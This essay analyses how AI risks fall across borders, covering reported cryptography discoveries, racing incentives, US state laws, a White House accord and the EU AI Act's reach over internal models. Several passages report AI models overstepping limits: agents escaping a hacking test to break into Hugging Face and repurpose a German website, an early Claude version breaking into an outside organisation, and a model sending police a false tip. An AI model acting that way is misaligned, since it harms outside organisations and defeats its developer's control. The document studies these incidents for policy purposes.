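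Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei also reports a request but found it unclear whether every company had complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputed these accounts on December 8. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The NSA probably did make some request, since several news organisations reported one, but its terms remain uncertain.

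### What an announcement gives away

News that a weakness exists can help an attacker even without the details. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency would have to spend $100 million to search for a weakness worth $1 billion to it. If the agency thinks the search has a 5% chance of success, the expected payoff is $50 million, which is less than the search would cost. If an announcement persuades it that the chance is 30%, the expected payoff rises to $300 million and the search becomes worthwhile.

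The news mattered more for cryptography than for ordinary software. People already assumed that operating systems contained undiscovered flaws, so the surprise in April was that a model could find so many. But researchers had attacked the main cryptographic methods for decades, so a newcomer might reasonably have expected to find nothing.

Hints can also narrow the search. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that the December 3 statement from NIST (2026), the American agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, named no algorithms. Outsiders still started guessing. One respected engineer inferred what the companies might have found from the methods that the NSA's advice singled out. He may be wrong, but a hostile government can read the same advice.

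However, Pimpale (2026) had already argued in September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that AI might break the mathematics behind much of today's encryption. Anyone following AI's progress in mathematics had reason to look for such weaknesses, so the December warning may have changed few attackers' plans. It would also have been hard to persuade millions of organisations to replace their cryptography quickly without telling them why.

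The warnings themselves did some damage. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on cryptography, plunged as investors tried to make sense of conflicting messages. Owners in every country lost money. Soghoian worries more that organisations rushing to upgrade could take down important systems.

### Who bears the risk and who benefits

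A hospital in Nairobi that runs its records on Linux would be at risk if someone leaked an unfixed Linux flaw from a laboratory in San Francisco, even if the hospital had never bought anything from an AI company. The risk depends on what software and cryptography people use, and most countries use much the same. About three-quarters of the losses would therefore fall outside the United States if they followed economic output, and 96% if they followed population.

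Losses would also depend on how quickly organisations install fixes, and those with little money for security tend to be slow, even in rich countries. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that could find and exploit longstanding weaknesses.

Finding a flaw early also benefits people abroad. Once the maintainers of Linux fix the flaw, the hospital in Nairobi can install the fix without paying the people who found the flaw. Anthropic estimates very roughly that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. If early discovery reduced that by 1%, it would save $5 billion a year, perhaps $3.75 billion of it for people outside the United States.

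Testing models for dangerous capabilities helps protect people abroad, an important difference from the Trail smelter, whose smoke didn't benefit the farmers downwind. If foreigners got such testing banned, they would lose that protection, and the models might have the capabilities anyway. They have a better reason to care about how a developer handles its findings: whether it stores the details securely, tells software maintainers promptly and warns everyone who needs to act.

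Rules about such handling are process standards. An importing country could require any model on sale to refuse to help attack cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards of that kind in both their commercial and internal models. But a refusal by the model on sale would not protect anyone from a discovery the developer's own researchers had already made.

### If others would soon find the same things

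Developers can reply that they did not create these weaknesses and only found them shortly before somebody else would have.

There is some evidence that when one company develops a dangerous capability, others soon do too. Two companies separately found cryptographic weaknesses. Five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Politico reported that the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI about access to a new model that could also find flaws (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). In cybersecurity, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about six or seven months.

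But two leading American companies with similar methods and enormous budgets are a poor guide to how quickly a criminal gang would make the same discovery. Neither company has published its discovery dates, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the findings were.

Even if the objection is right, the date can matter a great deal. Suppose the world will finish replacing a weak cryptographic method in 48 months, and attackers would discover the weakness on their own after 36, leaving them 12 months to exploit it. Now suppose a developer discovers it today, and its warning cuts the replacement time to 24 months. Attackers then have 24 months to exploit the weakness if the details leak immediately, and no time if the details stay secret. The early discovery reduces the expected period of danger if the chance of such a leak is below one half.

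Replacing the method would not protect messages already recorded, because a spy can store encrypted messages today and read them once the weakness becomes known. Each month of delay lets a spy collect more, which is another reason to replace the method early.

The same reasoning applies to a pause in research. Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but not slower research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptographic methods earn trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Slowing legitimate research would therefore not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

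Her case is strongest if rivals are close behind and doing their own research. One source in Geo News said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A two-month pause would use up about two-thirds of a 90-day lead.

Her case is weaker if rivals are more likely to steal a discovery than to make it themselves. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the American work, and China could not steal discoveries that a pause had kept the companies from making. The better the companies guard their findings, the less a pause would do to protect people.

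### When some countries hear first

There are good reasons not to tell everyone about a weakness at once. With ordinary software, the finder usually tells the maintainer, who prepares a fix and offers it to all users. A few weeks of secrecy protect foreigners as much as anyone. Weaknesses in cryptography are harder to handle because no single maintainer can update every bank and government. Each has to plan its own replacement, and those told early can start before the others.

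In the example of the 48-month replacement, the discovery can make a country that acts on a warning safer, but leave a country that gets no warning or cannot afford to hurry less safe. Without the discovery, either country would face 12 months of danger. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the details leak immediately. A country that hears the warning and finishes in 24 months then faces an expected 6 months of danger. A country that still takes 48 months faces 48 months of danger if there is a leak and 12 if there isn't, for an average of 21.

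The home jurisdiction may also benefit from leaving the second country vulnerable, whereas Canada gained nothing from the damage that smoke did in Washington State. The NSA helps protect American communications, but it also breaks codes to read foreign ones. If it learns of a weakness before other governments do, it can move American systems to safer methods and use the weakness to spy on countries that have not moved. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done this with the companies' findings.

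The NSA may already have known about the weaknesses. Soghoian raises the question but says that only people with access to classified information can answer it. If the agency knew, the companies' discovery may have deprived it of a secret advantage and helped foreigners by forcing a public warning. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which suggests the NSA did not know, though he could speak only for what the British knew.

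The rules the NSA reportedly proposed would make disclosure more unequal. According to Geo News, the agency was considering requiring that it see any significant findings first, and that people in the AI industry hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. One source said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

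Other countries have some means of protecting themselves. The post-quantum standards are public, and anyone could read the NSA's December advice to hurry. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. But other governments lacked an early warning, and perhaps enough detail to decide which systems to replace first. By December, American officials had been discussing the problem with the companies for months. In their joint statement of December 2, the agencies urged an upgrade "with the interests of the American people front of mind".

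## Whether the developer's own country has reason enough to act

An importing country has little to ask of the United States if the American government would prevent the harm anyway, just to protect its own people. Whether the government would do so depends partly on how much of the harm Americans would suffer.

### How much of the harm would fall abroad

About 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or a little over 4%, live in the United States. If a disaster killed people everywhere at the same rate, about 96% of the deaths would occur abroad.

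Financial losses would probably follow wealth more closely than population. The United States produces about 26% of the world's output at market exchange rates, which gives a foreign share of 0.74. Harm that spread through computers might fall even more heavily on Americans, because American data centres use roughly 45% of the world's data-centre electricity, which would lower the foreign share to 0.55. But the location of computers is a poor guide to who depends on them. A Brazilian bank may keep its records in Virginia, and only about 5% of internet users are American.

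Covid-19 offers a rough check on the foreign share of harm. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites 1.3 million deaths in the United States and more than 7 million worldwide, so about 81% of recorded deaths occurred abroad. But many deaths in poorer countries went unrecorded. If the true total was 20 million and the American figure was accurate, the foreign share was about 94%.

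Acting alone, the home jurisdiction adopts a safeguard only if its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. If a share s of the benefit goes to other countries, the worldwide benefit must be more than 1/(1 − s) times the cost.

| If harm follows | American share | Foreign share | Worldwide benefit needed per $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 4% | 0.96 | $25 |
| Recorded Covid deaths | 19% | 0.81 | $5.40 |
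| Economic output | 26% | 0.74 | $3.85 |
| Data-centre electricity | 45% | 0.55 | $2.20 |

In the earlier example, a safeguard cost 30 and prevented harm of 100. Americans would avoid 4 of that harm if it were distributed by population, 26 if by output, and 45 if by data centres, so their government would pay for the safeguard only in the last case. If the same safeguard prevented harm of 1,000, Americans would avoid at least 40, and their government would pay in all three cases.

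The foreign share therefore matters most for safeguards whose benefits outweigh their burdens, but not by a huge margin. Encrypting model weights is cheap and probably passes every test in the table. Security that could stop a top-priority operation by a major state might slow a company's research for years. The benefits to the world could easily justify that delay even if the benefits to Americans alone would not.

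The population row weights all lives equally. Governments usually value a life by what their own citizens would pay to reduce a risk of death, and people in rich countries can pay more. On that basis, the foreign share of a worldwide disaster would be closer to the figure in the output row. The share also depends on the developer's home country. China has about 17% of the world's people, so for a Chinese developer the foreign share by population would be about 0.83.

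### The case that self-interest is enough

If an AI model killed most of humanity, the developer's home jurisdiction would suffer so much itself that its own loss may be reason enough to spend heavily on prevention, even if 96% of the victims were foreign. Its government would have lost most of its citizens. The company would have no customers, and its owners and staff would probably be dead too. The owners of the Trail smelter, by contrast, could damage farms in Washington State without harming themselves.

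Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has quantified this argument. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual American GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP because of a disease that killed around 0.3% of people.

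In Jones's model, a society faces a single chance of extinction at the end of a period, and can lower that chance by spending money beforehand. Spending the first dollar is worthwhile if, roughly,

ξT × φδ₀v > 1.

Here T is the length of the period in years, and δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove only a fraction φ of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a fraction ξ of the removable part. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption.

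Jones's main example uses a risk of 1%, a period of ten years, and a value of one half for both φ and ξ. By the end of the period, a typical 40-year-old has 30 years left to live instead of 40, and after discounting, v is about 120. The first part of the formula is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the second is 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6. Their product is 3, so spending is worthwhile.

The best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%. If the initial risk were half as high, the best amount would still be 8.3% of GDP a year.

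Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

These results leave out the value of future generations and use American figures for income and the value of life, so they can be read as advice to a government that cares only about living Americans. For such a government, cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth about $340 billion, more than 1% of American GDP.

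A government that took this advice would give foreigners fairly little reason to complain. In one variation, Jones adds some concern for future generations, which triples the value of what extinction would destroy. Optimal spending rises to 29.5% of GDP, and the remaining risk falls to 0.56%. The arithmetic would be the same if the government instead gave all foreigners together twice the weight of its own citizens. A purely selfish government would already achieve three-quarters of that reduction in risk.

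*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, discusses the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", an actor that gains enough from a public good to provide it regardless of what others do. By Jones's numbers, the United States would be such an actor.

Yet no government spends close to these amounts. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even at a 1% risk, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid it, while actual spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of the world economy. A comparison published in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, put one measure of spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. Jones may have misjudged the risk or how much spending can reduce it, but there are also reasons a country might do too little even if the numbers are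 right.

### Gains that go to the developer

The people who decide how carefully to build a model receive much of the gain from building it quickly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out for investors a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

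Suppose that skipping a month of security work would earn a company worth $2 trillion an extra $10 billion, but would add a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that kills everyone. The company's expected loss in value is $20 million. Counting the lives of its 10,000 owners and staff at $10 million each adds $1 million. At the same value per life, the expected loss to all Americans is $34 billion. The company would skip the work if it considered only its own interests, but a government that looked after Americans would forbid the company to skip it.

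The American government would no longer have enough reason of its own to act if skipping the month were worth more to the American economy. If it were worth $50 billion, a government that counted only American losses of $34 billion would allow it. Foreigners would lose almost another $100 billion, if their lives are valued in proportion to economic output. Foreign customers would also gain from getting a better model sooner, and importing countries would have to weigh those gains before asking for a delay.

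Courts could narrow the gap by making developers pay for the harm they do. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that liability law remains mostly national while harm from AI crosses borders. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. His claim never went ahead, but it raised questions about which country's courts should hear such a case and whose law should apply. Even good liability rules would do little about the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the damage.

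### Races between companies and between countries

Competition can make people risk a disaster that would kill them too. *Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how, using a model in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

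A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning without one is worth 1. If a rival wins safely, the losers get 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If e = 1, the follower gets nothing from losing, so it would give up almost any amount of safety to win. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If e = 0.5, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.4, which still leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The follower then expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from losing, so it would gain nothing by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2 to win.

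In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 can therefore be completely safe if e is 0.2 or less. Every team loses everything in a disaster, but this shared danger is not enough to make them careful unless they are also willing to see another team win.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to three AI companies. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, but keeps the commercial advantage of finishing early. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses the best human experts in every field. In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to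 6%. If racing carries a 25% chance instead, a common limit reduces it to about 4%.

The starting probabilities are assumptions, and Gan treats them as a scenario rather than a forecast. The more useful result is that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that a common limit would bring.

A race between American companies may keep them from being careful even if they fear disaster, but the American government could impose a common limit on all of them. It might still fail to act because of a race between countries. If American officials expect China to take the lead whenever American companies slow down, they will count the lost lead against every safeguard that takes time.

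Countries have accepted this kind of risk before. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. In 1968 one crashed in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and scattered radioactive material over the ice. The United States thought the military advantage was worth the danger to itself, but Danes also bore part of the danger and had much less say in the decision.

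*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race to build AI with general human-level abilities is in nobody's interest, because it would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and might not give the winner a decisive advantage. The second claim is central to the dispute. If losing would be tolerable, enmity is low and a country can be careful. For officials who believe that the winner will dominate everyone else, enmity is high, and they may race even if they accept the paper's warnings about catastrophe.

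### Disagreement about the odds

Jones's advice depends on how likely a government thinks catastrophe is. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Some officials and developers think the risk is much lower.

At a risk of 0.1%, with the other values unchanged, the product in Jones's formula falls from 3 to 0.3, and a government that counts only its own people should spend nothing. Giving every life in the world equal weight would multiply the product by 25, to 7.5, and make spending worthwhile. Valuing foreign lives in proportion to economic output gives about 1.15, which is only just enough to justify spending. A high foreign share can therefore determine whether any spending is worthwhile when the risk is low, but when the risk is high, the home jurisdiction has enough at stake to spend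 a great deal anyway.

American officials could also be wrong about the risk, in which case they would be failing Americans as well as foreigners. Other governments would then do better to offer evidence than to demand that Americans care more about people abroad. But those governments may have little evidence to offer, since the companies hold most of it, and they could be wrong about the risk too.

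Beliefs about risk also affect racing. Gan describes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high. An official who thinks the danger is small may therefore spend too little on safeguards and see no reason to slow down.

### What California, New York and Washington have done

Several frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are based in California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to models in internal use as well as models on sale. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, both laws require developers to plan how they will manage the risks of internal use, carry out those plans and report on their safeguards and any remaining risk.

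Both laws also protect non-residents. As passed in 2025, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The victims can live anywhere. A plan that prevents theft of a model's weights protects people in Nairobi as much as people in Los Angeles, because the developer cannot secure the weights for Californians alone.

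California's decision to act is some evidence against premise 3. The state has about 0.5% of the world's people, so if harm were proportional to population, a purely selfish California would adopt a safeguard only if each dollar it cost the state produced more than $200 of worldwide benefit. Perhaps its legislators cared about people elsewhere, or perhaps they expected the law to cost very little, since plans and reports are much cheaper than a long delay.

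The law is weaker for people abroad in other ways. It lets developers decide how much security is enough, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with a $10 billion gain from moving faster. Large developers send summaries of their internal risk assessments to California's emergency services office, which has no general duty to warn foreign governments. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government might not learn of a theft in time to prepare. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers send indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence. That makes sense for security, but it leaves foreigners less able to judge the threat from insiders, one of the main routes to theft.

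The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI of all kinds. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The controls cover models "during training and deployment" and are supposed to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face.

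The accord mentions a positive future for "the American people and the world", but it gives the rest of the world no role and sets no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies agreed to in December. By December 31, each company must form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold their first board reviews by the same date. The list includes no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

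The companies face no penalty if they break these promises, and they need not publish the audit results. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu. Congress could go further. A draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, dated June 2, includes sections on transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection.

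The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, raising every company's spending on safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to only about 54%, partly because the companies respond by racing faster. With the same spending and a common limit on research, the chance would be about 4%. The audits might do more good than this suggests, since the model doesn't measure how well monitoring works.

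Another federal programme seems more clearly designed for Americans. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the President to publish a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and describes a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to them. Early access could help American officials find a danger and get the developer to fix it, which would protect everyone. It could also let them prepare American systems first, or use a model's discoveries against other countries.

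### What the home jurisdiction leaves undone

Premise 3 is therefore only partly right. The United States has good reason of its own to want cheap safeguards, and expensive ones against a catastrophe it considers likely. It has less reason to pay for expensive safeguards when other countries would get most of the benefit, and it may not want to share information that gives it an advantage.

| Channel | Who is harmed | Home incentive to prevent it | Harm left for others |
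|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or copied models | Criminals' victims worldwide (foreign share about 0.74), or mainly Americans if a rival state is the thief | Strong, because theft costs the country its technological and military lead | Attacks on other countries that only very expensive security would prevent |
| Models acting outside their developer's control | Mostly American organisations among the known victims, but everyone if people lose control permanently (about 0.96) | Weak for small break-ins abroad; strong for catastrophe if officials think it likely, but racing weakens it | Break-ins that foreign victims never notice, and catastrophic risk that the home jurisdiction accepts to stay ahead |
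| Dangerous capabilities and discoveries | Users of the same software and cryptography worldwide (about 0.74 to 0.96) | Strong for protecting American systems; mixed for foreign ones, which its spies may want to enter | Late or incomplete warnings, and longer exposure for countries that are slow to replace weak systems |

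## How far European law reaches models used only inside foreign companies

The European Union has probably gone further than any other importing jurisdiction in claiming authority over how foreign companies develop AI. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on developers of frontier models wherever they are based. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that neglect those duties. But the duties depend on a model reaching the European market. If OpenAI's researchers in San Francisco used a model that the company never sold, and it broke into a hospital's network in Lyon, lawyers would disagree about whether the Act applied.

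### When a developer's duties begin

The Act treats models and systems separately. A *general-purpose AI model* can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. An *AI system* is a model together with whatever lets people use it or lets it act, such as a chat window or a command line. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models behind it are general-purpose models.

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the company is based. A company *places a model on the market* when it first supplies it there "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Every such company must document its model and summarise the training data. For models that pose *systemic risk*, Article 55 also requires developers to test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report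 serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Much of this is process regulation, including the duty to keep the weights secure. Pistillo points out that developers must manage systemic risk throughout the life of a model covered by the Act, including during development before it reaches the market. A company that plans a European launch therefore has to protect its checkpoints long beforehand. It is much less clear what the company owes Europeans if it does not plan to sell the model.

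Three provisions take some research and pre-market work out of the Act:

- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions.
- Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose model.

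Under recital 97 of the Act's preamble, the duties for models also should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

On a plain reading of these provisions, the Act does not cover a laboratory prototype. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), takes roughly this view of the models that broke into Hugging Face, though it accepts that the law is arguable. It blames legislators for assuming that a model stays the same once finished, when developers now keep upgrading existing ones.

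### Arguments for covering internal use

California's SB 53 expressly mentions internal use, but the AI Act does not. Pistillo still finds several ways the Act could cover internal use, though he considers the question open.

One argument relies on a company's European staff. Suppose an American developer gives engineers in its Dublin office a coding agent that it doesn't sell. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service, including by supplying them "for own use in the Union". It also applies to anyone established in the Union who uses a system under their own authority, which could describe the Dublin office.

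That covers the system, but the duties on theft and systemic risk apply to the model. Pistillo connects the two through another part of recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work inside a company, so most internal use in Europe would meet this condition.

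The connection's weak point is that it rests on a recital. The article applies to models only when a company places them on the market. Courts use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it, and Pistillo relies on that principle when he rejects a broad reading of a different recital. The developer could also withhold the agent from Dublin. Its engineers there would lose a useful tool, but Europeans would be in just as much danger if the agent were stolen or escaped.

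Pistillo replies that if the Act left out general-purpose models, it would oddly cover a company's internal use of a narrow, fairly weak AI system but not of its most capable one. He concedes that this may be consistent with the rest of the Act, since some lawyers see the duties for general-purpose models as a lighter version of those for systems.

Another argument relies on Article 2(1)(c), which covers companies outside the Union if their AI system's output is used inside it. In Pistillo's example, a company runs a research agent abroad and sends the results to colleagues in Europe, who use them in their work. The company could avoid coverage by keeping the results outside the Union. The provision also applies only to systems. Recital 97 would extend it to the model only if the company had put the system into service, which the Act defines as supply for use in the Union.

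If an escaped agent runs commands on a German server, the server's owner suffers from the commands but doesn't use them in any ordinary sense. This counts against treating the commands as output used in the Union. Harm in Europe gives the EU a reason to care about a model, but it does not by itself bring the model under the Act.

The third argument comes from the Commission's guidelines, which give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of one placed on the market. Pistillo supports this reading with definitions from other EU laws. A law against deforestation, for instance, treats goods as part of a commercial activity if a trader uses them in its own business. By analogy, a developer might place a model on the market by giving it to its European staff.

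This reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market", which would not normally cover a company's internal use of its own product. Pistillo admits that it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The guideline also has to fit with recital 97, so it presumably means internal processes that are essential to a product or affect people's rights. The guidelines are useful evidence of how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

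### How much research is exempt

Even if the Act generally covers internal use, a developer could claim the research exemption in Article 2(6). Pistillo thinks this would seldom work, because the exemption requires scientific research to be the model's sole purpose. The preamble separately mentions product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the model or system enters service.

He borrows from EU chemicals law to tell the two kinds of research apart. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and separates it from work to develop a product or improve its manufacture. By analogy, the exemption would cover a deliberately flawed model that researchers train to study deception in a laboratory, but not an agent that makes the company's next training run more efficient.

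The analogy has problems, and Pistillo raises several of them himself. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous pure-science project. EU data protection law defines scientific research much more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work, and a developer would presumably prefer that definition. The purpose of research can also change, since a discovery about how models learn may become the basis of a product a year later.

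Under Article 2(8), a hacking test on a closed network looks exempt, but a test against real organisations does not. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents turned the first kind of test into the second without anyone at OpenAI deciding that they should. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, it is unclear how the exemption would apply to such an escape. If the exemption depends on what the developer intended, a company whose test escaped through carelessness could still be exempt. If it depends on what happened, a company might not know which rules applied to its test until something went wrong.

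Pistillo's reading also limits the exemption in Article 2(8), which covers only the period before a system enters service. The exemption would end once staff in Europe start using the model for ordinary work, even if the company keeps testing it.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company can comply by other means. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

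The Code's chapter on safety and security is more explicit than the Act about internal use, and defines the use of a model to include use by the company that signed. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and to continue developing, selling or using it only if they find those risks acceptable. They must treat the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. For each model, they also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a report that covers:

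- how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models
- which versions it sells or uses, and how their risks and safeguards differ
- how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models

The Code also sets out how to report serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It must send what it knows by then and record what is missing. Its reports must also include any related patterns it has noticed, such as near misses.

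These promises would have told European regulators much about the internal models of 2026, but the Code cannot extend the Act's scope. A developer that considers a prototype outside the Act has no duty to report on it. The prototype would come up only indirectly, for example if the company used it to develop a model sold in Europe and described that use in that model's report.

### Three test cases

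The Act is most likely to apply when a released model misbehaves in a later internal test, because Article 2(8) exempts only what happens before release and the duty to manage a model's systemic risks continues afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for months when it sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip during such a test. Anthropic could still argue that it did not have to report the incident, since the tip went to spam and did little harm. That argument would fail if the model had instead deleted a European hospital's patient records.

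It is harder to tell whether the Act covers an unreleased version of a released model. OpenAI ran its hacking test on GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that customers get. If the weights were the same, it would be strange to treat the tested version as a new model outside the Act. The Commission's guidelines also treat a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. Under the Code, the company has to describe the versions it uses and how their safeguards differ, which would make little sense if only the commercial version were covered.

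Whether European law applies could depend on timing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation in January 2026. If a developer has not yet released any version of a model, it can rely on both Article 2(8) and Article 3(63). However, Pistillo cites Anthropic's statement that staff were using several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during late-stage training. If any of those staff were in Europe, the system might already have been in service. Once a developer decides to sell such a model in Europe, its risk assessment should cover what happened in earlier tests. Anthropic learned of the January break-in too late to include it in an assessment before release.

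A model used only abroad and never meant for release probably falls outside the Act. OpenAI's research prototype, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face, may be an example. If no one in Europe used the prototype or its output, none of Pistillo's arguments would easily apply. OpenAI might lose recital 97's exemption for purely internal processes, because a break-in that exposes private data affects people's rights. But losing the exemption would not place the prototype on the European market.

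For now, this gap may be fairly small. Pistillo cites a METR estimate that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Most of the strongest models therefore seem to have eventually reached the market or been overtaken by public models. The gap would grow if companies kept their most dangerous models for themselves, as some of their employees are now discussing.

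### Which incidents developers must report

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, so it apparently accepted that the Act could apply to something that happened in an internal test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also holds that the incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be.

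A future incident could fall outside the law in at least two ways. One depends on which model causes it. Sol was among the models that attacked Hugging Face, and The Next Web described it as OpenAI's flagship. MLex called the models unreleased, which is true of the prototype. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it did not have to report the incident to the EU.

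The other is the kind of harm. A serious incident has to lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of personal data could qualify as a breach of those duties. An attack that a volunteer stops in time might not qualify, because it leads to none of these harms.

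OpenAI seems to have taken a narrow view of the law's reach. Around the start of September, it emerged that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised message board, and that OpenAI had not reported this to the AI Office. The damage seems to have been slight, but the site is probably in Europe, which would make it one of the first publicly known victims there.

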